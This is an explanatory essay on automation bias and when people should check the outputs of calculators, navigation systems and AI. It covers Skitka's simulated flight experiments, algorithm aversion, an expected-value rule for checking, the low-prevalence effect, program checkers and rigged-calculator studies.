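# Trust in calculators, satellite navigation and AI: what people do with machine outputs they have not checked

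## What automation bias is and how it was first measured

Most people who use a calculator or a satellite navigation system act on its output without checking it. They pay the total a calculator shows for a restaurant bill, or follow an instruction to turn left. This usually works, but when the output is wrong, the user makes an error too. Psychologists call the tendency behind such errors *automation bias*, which means using a machine's cue instead of searching for information oneself.

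Both people have checked something. The diner typed the prices herself and would probably notice a total in the thousands. But she has not redone the addition, and if she typed 86 where the bill had 68, the total gives her little reason to suspect a mistake. The driver can see a clear road on the left, but he does not know whether it leads towards his destination or whether the map behind the instruction is up to date.

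An *output* is whatever a machine gives its user to act on, such as a number, a route, an alert, an answer or a piece of code. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on an output, whereas *trust* is an attitude, and a person can have either without the other. *Verification*, or checking, means comparing an output with something independent of the machine before acting on it. Running the same sum twice on the same calculator therefore does not count, even if it happens to catch a typing slip. The risk of not checking depends on the *error rate*, the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong in the conditions of use. The value of a check depends on both the error rate and the check's *detection rate*, which is the chance that a particular person making that check will catch an error if there is one.

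A *navigation system* here means satellite positioning together with the map data, routing software and instructions built on it. Using a navigation system or a calculator is *cognitive offloading*, which means handing part of a mental task to a tool while keeping control of the task. A *chatbot* is a program built on a language model (a system trained on text) that answers questions in ordinary language. Its users may hand over more than part of the task. Shaw and Nave use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a browser or a code editor.

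### The simulated flight task

Research on automation bias began in aviation, but its most useful numbers come from students at a desktop computer. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates each "flew" eight trials of a little over eight minutes.

The screen had four quadrants. In one, the student used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with a symbol for the aircraft, which took most of the student's attention. Another showed the aircraft crossing a map, and the student had to press a button at each waypoint. A third held gauges. When a needle went into the red zone, the student had ten seconds to press the right button before the gauge reset. The last quadrant was for an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Half the students had the aid, while the rest had only the map and gauges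 and did not know an aid existed.

The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. In six events it gave no message, although the map or the gauges showed that something needed doing. In another six it recommended an action that the map or the gauges contradicted. The experimenters had warned the aided students that the aid could fail in both ways, and had told them that all the other instruments were always accurate. Every student remembered this about the instruments afterwards, so none had reason to doubt which to believe when the aid and the instruments disagreed.

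The six missing messages were chances to make an *omission error*, which means missing a problem because the machine did not report it. The six bad recommendations were chances to make a *commission error*, which means following a wrong machine instruction even though better information was available. Skitka scored omissions leniently, counting any button press, even the wrong one, as noticing the event.

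Without the aid, students missed on average 0.18 of the six unreported events, or 3%. With it they missed 2.44, or 41%. These were the same events on the same gauges, so it is hard to put the difference down to anything except the presence of the aid. As for the wrong directives, the aided students followed 3.92 of the six on average. Only one student followed none of them, 23.1% followed all six, and another 23.1% followed five. (There is no unaided figure to set beside these, since nobody can follow a directive that never appears.)

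Yet the students with the aid did better overall. The table breaks down the average number of correct responses. Skitka reports the first and last rows, and the middle rows follow from her error counts by subtraction.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events the aid did not report | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events with a wrong directive | 2.08 | about 6 |
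| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid gave about eleven more correct responses on the ordinary events than students without it, but about six fewer on the twelve events where it failed. With enough extra failures per hundred events, the aided students would have done worse overall. The aid did not visibly save effort either. Aided students tracked the target no better than the others, found the session just as difficult and reported trying just as hard.

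The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unreported events, which is an accuracy of 59%, but Skitka's discussion gives 65%, and the abstract of *Automation* repeats that figure. The 65% is almost certainly the rate of commission errors (3.92 out of six), put in the wrong sentence. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), an industry account of the published version, reports error rates that match the means, with 65% for false prompts, 41% for missing prompts and 3% for students without the aid.

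### Low trust, high reliance

After the trials, the students estimated on average that the aid had been 81.35% reliable at reporting events and 81.89% reliable at giving correct directives. The true figure for both was 94%. Although they underestimated the aid and knew that the gauges were perfect, they still followed about two out of three wrong directives.

That needs some qualification, because an estimate of 81% is not very low, and the students gave it at the end, when they had had time to think about the aid's mistakes. It may not be what they believed during the task. Also, the more often a student thought the aid had given a wrong directive, the fewer commission errors that student made (a correlation of −0.44). In her text, Skitka concludes the opposite, that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. But the variable in her table is the estimated share of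 failures, so the negative correlation means that students who doubted the aid more made fewer errors. Even this does not show that doubt prevents errors, because a student who looked at the gauges would catch more wrong directives, and so would both follow fewer and report more.

Errors correlated more strongly with students' agreement that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints (0.66 for commission errors and 0.44 for omission errors). The analysis covered only 39 students, and these answers too came after the event. Still, the results suggest that handing over the job of watching matters at least as much as thinking highly of the machine.

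*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes the same experiment with a different emphasis. Its abstract reports that participants without automation outperformed those with "a very but not perfectly reliable automated aid" on a monitoring task, then describes the two kinds of error. It omits the aided group's overall advantage. Both accounts are correct, since the abstract is about monitoring and the NASA report also counts all 100 events. But someone who read only the abstract would probably conclude, wrongly, that the aid did more harm than good in this experiment. Aviation Today gave its readers the more negative account, with all three error rates and no mention of the five-point gain.

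The paper also called the experiment the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. That slightly overstates its novelty, because Mosier, Palmer and Degani had compared pilots using paper checklists with pilots using automated ones in 1992. The student experiment added a control group that faced exactly the same events, which makes it possible to attribute the misses to the aid.

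### Not looking, or not believing

A student could make a commission error either by never looking at the gauge or by seeing that it disagreed with the computer and going with the computer anyway. It was impossible to tell from the flight task which had happened, so Skitka ran a further study in which nobody could miss the conflicting evidence.

Seventy students read a scenario in which they were flying a two-engine aircraft, heard a loud bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. Each student chose which engine to turn off in 18 versions of the scenario, which differed in the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and in the distance to the nearest airport. Skitka scored following the computer as +1 and following the gauges as −1.

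The average was 0.01. When one source was more reliable, the great majority went with it, whether it was the gauges or the computer. When the two were equally reliable, there was no significant preference for either, and the distance to the airport made no difference. The average combines two groups, one leaning modestly towards the gauges and one towards the computer, but there was no general preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people made commission errors in the flight task because they acted before looking at any other information.

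That seems a fair reading, though a student answering a written question is not operating a joystick or working under time pressure. The experimenters also made sure that every student understood what each source recommended, which is roughly the step that people skip in practice.

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) call automation bias *weak* when users follow a cue without consulting accessible evidence against it, and *strong* when they follow it despite being aware of that evidence. They liken the weak form to negligence and treat the strong form as a kind of deference to the machine. Skitka's scenario study provides evidence for the weak form but little for the strong one.

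They also point out that an error counts as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available. A pilot who follows a bad instruction when no instrument disagrees with it has made an error, but has not shown automation bias. The same is true of the diner with the mistyped price, unless she had some idea of what the meal should cost. A driver who follows a spoken navigation instruction to turn past a road-closed sign is a much clearer case.

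### Professional pilots

Professional pilots made the same kinds of error as students in a psychology course, although the pilots presumably cared about the imaginary aircraft and the students may not have cared much.

In the 1992 checklist study, as Jovchevski and colleagues describe it, an automated checklist advised pilots in a simulator to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots with the automated checklist, 75% did so. Of those with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake without a computer suggesting it.

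In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers put pilots of highly automated aircraft through simulated flights and tried to make some of them feel more accountable for their performance. The manipulation had no significant effect. In a post hoc analysis, however, the researchers found that pilots who reported feeling accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it against other cues and less likely to make errors. This may only mean that careful pilots tend both to feel responsible and to check things, and it does not show that an employer can make people feel accountable. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the more experienced pilots in this study were more prone to omission errors.

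Some of the pilots also remembered cues that had not been there. Aviation Today describes what look like the same flights, from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The researchers reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. When the alerting system announced a fire that did not exist, virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. Yet on the questionnaire afterwards they answered that such an alert was not sufficient by itself, and that without other signs of fire it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew the right procedure, and the false memories suggest that at least some of them believed they had followed it. This does not fit neatly into either the weak or the strong form of the bias. It also makes people's own reports of how much they check rather poor evidence.

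### A second person and a warning

Skitka tested whether two people would be more likely than one to check the aid, using a shorter version of the flight task. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in two-person crews. The co-pilots shared responsibility for monitoring and also had 75 two-digit multiplication problems to keep them busy. The study also varied what the students learned beforehand. Some were told that they *could* check the aid's directives against the instruments, and others that they *must*. A third group was told to check and also learned about omission and commission errors by name and how to prevent them. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared next to every directive.

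Two-person crews made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. Neither the on-screen reminder nor telling people that they must check had a measurable effect. Only explaining the bias helped. Students who received the explanation followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directives, compared with 3.31 in the "must" group and 3.84 in the "could" group, which had the ordinary instructions. This was about a third fewer than in the "could" group, but still more than two in five. No intervention affected omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six across all conditions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in the published version.

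The study did not test the reason for the difference, but a plausible one is that a wrong directive appears on the screen, and a person who has heard about commission errors can take it as a prompt to check the gauge. When the aid misses a problem, nothing appears, so a person can catch the problem only by watching the gauges the whole time, which is the work the aid was meant to take over.

### Where attention goes

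The best-known general explanation of automation bias comes from *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), in which Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed two bodies of research that had developed mostly separately. One dealt with automation bias and the other with *complacency*, when operators with several tasks monitor the automated one too little. They argued that both involve how people allocate attention.

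In their account, roughly, a person has too many tasks to attend to, and a machine handles one of them so well that checking the raw information for it almost never turns up anything new. The person's attention shifts to the tasks that no machine covers. Each time nothing goes wrong, the shift seems justified, and the person checks a little less often. Eventually the machine fails when the person isn't checking. If it gives no alert, the person misses the problem, which is an omission error. If it gives a wrong instruction, the person has little else to go on and follows it, which is a commission error.

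This explanation fits the flight task well, where the joystick needed constant attention and the gauges seldom did. It also explains how people can rely heavily on an aid they trust little, because their attention can drift away from a gauge without their deciding to believe the aid. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and novices, and found that simple practice does not overcome it.

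This account does not fully explain everyday reliance. On their analysis, complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention, but a person using a calculator often has nothing else to do. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, who also found automation bias when people had only one task, such as reading computer-interpreted heart traces or searching medical images for cancers. People with time to spare may still not check because checking takes effort and usually finds no error.

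Researchers dispute how much of the remainder is simply too much trust. Parasuraman and Manzey attributed both complacency and automation bias to "overtrust". Skitka and her co-authors argued in 2000, in a passage that Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, that belief in the superior judgement of computers is only weakly connected with commission errors, and that vigilance and effort matter far more once the contrary information takes some work to find. Skitka's own student data fall somewhere between these positions. The belief that following the aid made one's responses more accurate had a correlation of 0.59 with commission errors, which is not weak. But that belief was true for 88 of 100 events, and a student can believe that the aid helps without believing that it is better than the gauges.

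The machine's design also affects automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues, drawing on Parasuraman and Manzey, note that the bias tends to grow when an aid recommends a specific action instead of just supporting the user's analysis, and when users get no indication of the aid's confidence in each case. A spoken "turn left" recommends a specific action, normally without any indication of how accurate the map is at that junction.

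### The opposite error

Accepting outputs that one should have rejected is *overreliance*. People also make the reverse mistake, *underreliance*, by rejecting outputs that they should have accepted. Even Skitka's experiment may show a trace of it, since aided students failed to respond correctly to about five of the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, although some students may just have been too slow. Parasuraman and Riley described this problem in 1997 as *disuse*, in which operators fail to use automation that is better than the manual method because they underestimate its reliability.

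Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran the best-known experiments on distrust of algorithms. Participants in forecasting tasks chose whether to tie a cash reward to an algorithm's forecasts or to a human's. People who had seen algorithms err were "less likely to choose them over an inferior human forecaster", according to a passage from the paper quoted in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, a review for forensic scientists. The effect appeared in two domains, and in one of them the human forecasters produced nearly twice as much error as the algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues called the effect *algorithm aversion*. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* sets out one proposed explanation, which is that people expect a machine to be perfect, so a single error looks like proof that it does not work, whereas they put a human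 forecaster's error down to circumstances.

Logg and colleagues found instead that people preferred algorithmic judgement to human judgement, and called this *algorithm appreciation*. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* treats this preference as sensible on analytical tasks, and cites a meta-analysis of 136 studies in which algorithms were on average 10% more accurate than human judgement.

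The two results conflict less than their names suggest, because the studies put people in different situations. Dietvorst and colleagues measured how watching an algorithm fail affected people's willingness to choose it. Their finding implies that people who had not seen it fail were more willing to choose it, which is close to what Logg and colleagues reported. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, a 2026 paper with a survey of this literature, notes that people who are not experts in the subject give algorithmic advice the most weight. The kind of task also matters, since people still tend to prefer a human's advice on medical questions, or on whether somebody will find a joke funny. Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "aversion". *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* points out that some researchers use the word only when the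 algorithm is recognisably the best option available, while others apply it to any basic disapproval of algorithms.

Skitka's students had a dozen chances to see the aid fail and rated it less reliable as a result, but they kept relying on it. Algorithm aversion predicts that they would have stopped. The most likely reason they didn't is the form of the decision. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to choose explicitly between two forecasters, and remembering one forecaster's error is an obvious reason to choose the other. Skitka's students never had to choose between the aid and the gauges. Messages kept arriving while they were busy with the joystick, and to reject one they had to stop and look. If this explanation is right, the same driver could decide not to use a navigation system after one bad trip, yet follow its directions on a day when it happens to be running. This is conjecture,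 since neither experiment varied the form of the choice.

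## When it is reasonable to accept an output unchecked

Leaving an output unchecked is a mistake only if checking it would have been worthwhile. A short expected-value calculation shows when this is the case.

Let p be the chance that the output is wrong, given everything the user can already see. Let d be the detection rate of the check the user could make, c the cost of that check in money, time and effort, and L the loss the user would avoid by finding the error in time. A user who accepts the output unchecked expects to lose p × L. A user who checks pays c for certain, and still suffers the loss if the output is wrong and the check misses the error, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is therefore the cheaper choice when

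p × d × L > c

The value of p depends on the particular output as well as on the machine. A diner whose calculator shows a tip of $900 on a $60 meal should put p close to 1, however reliable calculators are. L is the loss from acting on the error minus the cost of correcting it, because an error still has to be corrected after it is found. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a formal model of handing work to an AI system, includes the cost of redoing the task once the worker has detected an error.

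The table applies the rule to three cases. All the numbers in it are invented.

| Output and check | p | d | L | p × d × L | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant tip, rough estimate | 0.01 | 0.9 | $5 | 4.5 cents | about 1 cent |
| Legal citation, looking it up | 0.05 | 1 | $5,000 | $250 | about $8 |
| Expert answer the user cannot judge, own research | 0.05 | 0.05 | $5,000 | $12.50 | $500 |

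If a diner values her time at $18 an hour, a rough estimate of the tip takes about two seconds and costs her a cent, so it is worth making. Working out the percentage on paper would take perhaps half a minute and cost 15 cents, which is more than it would save her on average even if it caught every error.

The expected benefit of looking up the citation is about thirty times the effort, and the check would still be worthwhile if only one citation in 600 were wrong. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) similarly advises students to match their checking to each tool's record of failure and to check every generated reference individually.

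Checking a sample of claims is much less effective in a long document than in a short one. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) illustrates this with a calculation that assumes a document is equally likely to contain no false claims or exactly two. If there are two, a reader who checks five claims will miss both about 22% of the time in a document with 10 claims and about 88% of the time in one with 80. To be 80% sure that a document is clean after finding no false claims in the sample, the reader must check 5 claims out of 10, but 40 out of 80. To be 90% sure, the reader must check 7 out of 10 or 53 out of 80.

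For the expert answer, the user would spend $500 on research to save an expected $12.50. Accepting the answer unchecked is better, but leaves an expected loss of $250, so someone other than the user must do the checking. A specialist who would catch nine errors in ten would save an expected $225, so hiring one is worthwhile at any fee below that. If the specialist charges more, users have to share the cost. A manufacturer or regulator that tests a tool once on behalf of ten thousand people can spend far more on the test than any one of them could.

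The user could also ignore the answer. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that act on stored information, adds this option to the calculation. If ignoring the expert's answer costs $100, ignoring it is better than accepting it, which has an expected loss of $250. The benefit of a check is then that the user may be able to use the answer after all. Since the answer is right 95% of the time, even a perfect check is worth at most $95, however large L becomes. When the stakes are very high and a check is expensive, the reasonable choice can be to ignore the output.

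### What the simple rule leaves out

A check is worthless if every possible result would lead to the same decision. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) tested whether language models avoid such checks when they can pay to test a collaborator before relying on it, with all the costs written down. The models sometimes checked too much, buying 108 tests that were not worth their price, 61 of which would have been worthless even if free. In one scenario, the test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046, but six of the seven models still bought it.

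People who check outputs also raise false alarms. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in the outputs of an AI system that assesses teaching videos, then asked experts how far they agreed with each output. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points out and 55% of those that were four points out. If 5% of the outputs were wrong, experts checking 100 outputs at these rates would catch about two of the five errors and raise nine or ten false alarms. The time people spend on false alarms is part of c.

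A check provides information about the machine as well as the output. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), users choose between solving a task alone, accepting an AI's answer and verifying it, and they learn the truth about the AI only when they verify. Unverified use gives them a noisier and over-optimistic signal. A person with a new tool may therefore benefit from checking the first twenty outputs, even if none of those checks would be worth the effort on its own, because they provide an estimate of p for later outputs.

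People don't usually do this arithmetic in a restaurant, and applying the rule itself takes time and effort. An article in The Conversation pointed out that people cannot spend their time deciding whether to trust every tool they use. They can instead form a habit for each kind of output, such as glancing at totals and looking up citations. The rule is more useful for judging those habits than for making each decision.

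### How often an aid can fail and still help

Some users will never check, and for them the choice is whether to use the machine at all. The counts from Skitka's flight task give a rough idea of how reliable an aid has to be to help such users. On the 88 routine events, the aid raised the share of correct responses by about 12.7 percentage points. On the 12 events it got wrong, it lowered the share by about 51.6 points. If the aid fails on a fraction q of all events, it helps on balance as long as

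12.7 × (1 − q) > 51.6 × q

Having the aid improves overall results when it fails on fewer than about 20 events in 100. It failed on 12 in 100, so the students who had it did better overall than those who did not.

That calculation treats every event as equally important. If a mistake on an event where the aid fails is five times as serious as a mistake on a routine one, the 51.6 becomes 258 and the limit falls to about one event in twenty. With that weighting, the aid in the experiment did more harm than good.

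The 51.6 figure is probably too high. Students without the aid responded correctly to 82% of the routine events, but in Skitka's totals they have almost all of the other twelve right. This is probably because they were counted as correct on the six events with wrong directives, having received no directives to follow. On the six unreported events alone, the loss was about 37.7 points, which would put the limit at about one event in four.

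Both calculations also assume that the gain and loss per event stay fixed as the failure rate changes and that people do not adapt, though in practice they probably would. Students whose aid failed on one event in five might well have started watching the gauges, which would have made each failure less harmful. They would have had very little reason to watch them if the aid had failed only once in ten thousand events.

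### Why rare errors are harder to catch

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) demonstrated it with an artificial search task, and *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) measured it in a hospital.

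Over nine months, Evans and her colleagues slipped 100 mammograms into the normal work of 14 radiologists. Half of these mammograms showed cancer, but they were added so slowly that only about 1% of all the cases the radiologists read showed it. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session of about three hours, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed only 12%. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of these six readers, and seven were found by all six, so the cancers were visible, at least to someone who expected to see them.

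Besides the difference in prevalence, the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real. That seems right, but three hours of an unusual task may have kept the radiologists more alert than a normal working day would.

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people miss rare targets. People may demand more evidence before they report something unlikely, or they may stop searching sooner. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, they sometimes get into the habit of giving the "nothing there" response. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to drifting attention, an explanation similar to Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency.

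Telling people to try harder is unlikely to solve the problem. One of the mammography researchers told Scientific American that people have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over this part of their behaviour. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to fix it, including slowing people's responses and adding a second searcher. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

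Searching an X-ray differs from checking a machine's output, but *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same pattern in people who label data for AI systems, who missed a smaller share of the targets as the targets became more common. If the effect carries over to checking, d falls as p falls, so people catch a smaller share of a machine's errors when it makes fewer of them. With the mammography figures, a person checking 1,000 outputs would miss 60 of the 500 errors if half the outputs were wrong, and three of the 10 errors if 1% were wrong. The more reliable machine is still far safer, but its undetected errors are only 20 times rarer, even though its errors overall are 50 times rarer.

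This also means that a test with many planted errors probably overestimates the share of errors people catch in ordinary use. About a quarter of the individual ratings in *EduPanel* concerned planted errors. The same experts might catch fewer than 44% of errors if the system were wrong only once in a hundred times.

### When checking is cheaper than producing

Some answers take much less work to check than to find. Suppose a calculator shows that 7,387 ÷ 83 is 89. Multiplying 83 by 89 confirms this, and most people find that easier than long division. The difference is larger if the task is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 7,387. Someone who tries the prime numbers in order has to do 22 divisions before reaching 83, but checking the answer still takes one multiplication.

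Checking a division by multiplying back on the same calculator is better than repeating the division, though it is not a fully independent check. Multiplying back can reveal a fault that affects only division, such as the one in Intel's Pentium processor in 1994.

Computer scientists have found checks of this kind for much harder calculations. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with 1,000 rows each takes a billion multiplications by the ordinary method. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to test the answer with about three million. The test multiplies the claimed answer by a random column of zeros and ones. It then multiplies the second table by the same column, multiplies the first table by the result, and compares the two outcomes. If the claimed answer is wrong, each run has at least a 50% chance of detecting the error. Twenty runs with new random columns take about 6% of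 the original work and miss a wrong answer less than once in a million times.

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed a general theory of *program checkers*, which test whether a program's output is correct for one particular input. A checker must almost always accept the output if the program is correct on every input, and almost always reject the output if it is wrong, whatever the program does on other inputs.

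According to two grant summaries on Grantome, a database of research funding, proving that a program is correct for every input is hard, and ordinary testing gives no mathematical guarantee. A checker gives a probabilistic guarantee, but only for the input in question. The checker can even use the suspect program, according to one of the summaries, by running it on several related inputs and comparing the answers.

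In the checking rule, this makes d close to 1 and c low. The guarantee holds for each output separately, so d stays the same however rare errors become, unlike a person's detection rate.

A checker works only with an exact definition of a correct answer and an easy way to test for it. A driver can trace a suggested route on a paper map to confirm that it leads to the right town, but confirming that it is the fastest route means comparing it with the alternatives, which is most of the original problem. Nobody has an exact definition for testing an answer such as "this contract is enforceable", so the user still has to find an expert.

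### Whether one can be justified in trusting a result one cannot inspect

The rule requires a value for p, but a user usually cannot work it out by inspecting the machine. Philosophers disagree about what can justify believing a result without following how it was produced.

People already depended on experts in much the same way before computers existed. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that a layperson can rationally believe something without having the evidence for it, as long as she has good reason to think that an expert has that evidence. When she cannot gather the evidence or even understand it, he argued, insisting on her own judgement would make her beliefs less rational. She can check one expert only by relying on others. This matches the expert answer in the table, where the user's own research catches only one error in twenty.

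Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objected that Hardwig describes laypeople's trust in experts as blind, which makes it hard to see how that trust could be rationally justified. Goldman proposed judging experts by their track record instead. Ordinary people in 2000 could not work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether there is one. If someone's predictions keep coming true, people who can't follow the method can still tell that it works.

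Calculators and navigation systems have long track records. A driver who knows nothing about routing software can tell that he has arrived, but not whether another road would have been quicker. His experience is therefore good evidence that the system finds the destination and much weaker evidence that it finds the quickest route.

Goldman also pointed out that agreement from a second source adds evidence only if that source is more likely to agree with a right answer than with a wrong one. A source that copies the first will agree whether the answer is right or wrong. Two navigation apps that use the same out-of-date map will send a driver down the same closed road, so their agreement is no evidence that the road is open.

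Mathematicians faced a similar problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Appel and Haken acknowledged that nobody can check their proof without a computer. The proof has more than a thousand subcases, according to *Proofs Versus Experiments*, and some mathematicians also disliked its lack of structure.

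Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians had traditionally expected a proof to be *surveyable*, meaning that a person can go through it and confirm each step. In his view, anyone who accepted the four-colour theorem was relying on something like an experiment carried out by computer, so mathematics now included empirical evidence. The main difficulty with this view is that people also make mistakes when they check proofs. Ulrich Schmidt later found an error in the part of Appel and Haken's proof that had been worked through by hand, and Appel and Haken published a correction in 1989. Georges Gonthier has since put a proof of the theorem into a form that a small checking program can verify. People can inspect that program, though they still have to trust the computer. Mathematicians now also use this approach for proofs written by AI.

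Tyler Burge disagreed with Tymoczko in 1998. He had already argued, in a passage that Goldman quotes, that a person is entitled to accept an intelligible claim presented as true unless there are stronger reasons not to. Burge extended this to computers, and concluded that someone can learn a theorem from a computer without the justification becoming empirical. But a calculator displays a wrong total as clearly as a right one, so intelligibility is poor evidence of accuracy. In Goldman's example, a man describes passing cars to a listener whose eyes are closed. She may have some reason to believe him, but she loses it when she opens her eyes and sees that he is wearing a blindfold.

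Paul Humphreys argued that the problem affects computational science in general. He called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person who does not know everything about it that is relevant to whether its result is justified, and *essentially* opaque if human limits prevent her from knowing this. Most scientific simulations are essentially opaque because they involve too many steps. In a passage quoted in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology*, he concluded that "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency" in this field, but did not work out what should replace it. Julian Newman replied that opacity is often a sign of bad engineering. If programmers build software from well-separated parts, they can find and correct its errors without following every step of every run.

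Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, accept that simulations are opaque, and note that even good engineering hides details on purpose. They argue for *computational reliabilism*, the view that a researcher is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. The evidence for this comes from outside the calculation. Researchers can test whether the program solves its equations correctly, whether the results match measurements, and whether differently built models agree. They can also look at how similar simulations have done in the past. Expert judgement counts too, although they consider it weak by itself. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) applies this view to medical AI, and Durán has since extended it to algorithms more generally.

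One objection is that the tests may be opaque too, and someone has to show that they are reliable. Durán and Formanek require reasons for trusting the tests, but admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. In practice, it often ends with something people can observe directly, such as whether a bridge stays up.

A more serious problem for users is that a process is reliable only under particular conditions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a navigation system is right at 99.9% of junctions in cities and at 90% of junctions on forest tracks. Most driving takes place on ordinary roads, so the system's overall record will look excellent. The spoken instructions sound the same in both places, and a driver on a forest track who relies on the overall record will put p at about one in a thousand when it is one in ten.

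## Calculators that give wrong answers

Hardly anyone has seen a calculator get a sum wrong, so there is little everyday evidence about whether people would notice. Researchers have had to build faulty calculators to find out.

LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, gave some undergraduates at two American universities a calculator rigged to give wrong answers. The students believed they were helping to test a tutoring program. They answered maths questions on a computer with no time limit, and could use an on-screen calculator for six of the questions. In the first study, 120 of the 240 students had a calculator that gave answers 15% too high on the third and fifth questions. It showed 60 instead of 52 for 1994 minus 1942, and 648 instead of 563.83 for 6,766 divided by 12.

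The researchers counted a student as suspicious on a question if she typed in the whole calculation and then either gave the correct answer instead of the displayed one or typed the calculation in again. Retyping produced the same wrong answer, so some suspicious students may have accepted it, and the share who avoided the error is probably lower than the share who were suspicious. The measure leaves out students who had doubts but did nothing about them.

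Of the 94 students who used the rigged calculator for the subtraction, 20 were suspicious, as were 8 of the 109 who used it for the division. At the end, students could give feedback on the experience in a text box, and only 4 of the 120 mentioned a problem with the calculator. The feedback prompt did not mention the calculator, so more students may have noticed a problem.

A rough check would have exposed the division, since 12 × 600 is 7,200, which is already more than 6,766.

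### Bigger errors

In pilot tests with 61 students, LaCour and colleagues tried errors of 30%, 60%, 90% and 120%. Only the 120% error made students much more suspicious, so the researchers used it in two further studies, with 120 and 122 students. The calculator now gave 114 for the subtraction and about 1,240 for the division.

They also added two questions where the displayed answer broke a basic rule of arithmetic. The calculator showed −9 × −7 as −63, with the wrong sign, and 0.5 × 0.9 as 3.45, although multiplying two positive numbers below 1 always gives a result below 1. The table shows how many of the students who used the calculator for each question were suspicious of the answer.

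| Question | Study 1 (15% too high) | Study 2 (120% too high) | Study 3 (as Study 2, with a prize) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 20 of 94 (21%) | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 8 of 109 (7%) | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7 | not asked | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | not asked | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |

The percentages here are calculated from the counts. For Study 3, the published article gives 52.21% for the subtraction and 38.30% for the division, but neither matches its count. The division percentage equals 36 out of 94, the result for 0.5 × 0.9, so somebody probably copied a figure from one question to the other. If the division count is wrong instead, suspicion about the division rose to 38% rather than 30%.

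Most students accepted the division answers even when they were more than twice as large as they should have been. Answers that broke a rule drew no more attention than those that were only too large. However, many more students spoke up at the end, 47 of 120 in Study 2 and 54 of 122 in Study 3.

### What helped students notice

In each study, half the students saw the subtraction and the division as bare numbers, and the other half read a short scenario with each. For the subtraction, they had to work out how old their grandmother, born in 1942, was in 1994. For the division, they had to find the cost of each credit hour for a student who had paid $6,766 in tuition.

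In Study 1 the stories made no significant difference, but in Study 2 they raised the odds of suspicion about eightfold. In Study 3 the estimated increase was more than a hundredfold, which is too large to take literally, though the direction is the same. The results probably differ because a story helps only when the reader knows something that rules the answer out. For example, a grandmother could plausibly be 52 or 60, but not 114.

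When LaCour and colleagues combined the three studies, they found that the larger errors had no detectable effect on students who saw bare numbers. Almost all of the extra suspicion came from students who read the stories. This comparison is weaker than the one within each study, because the students in Study 1 attended a different university and were not randomly assigned to the smaller error.

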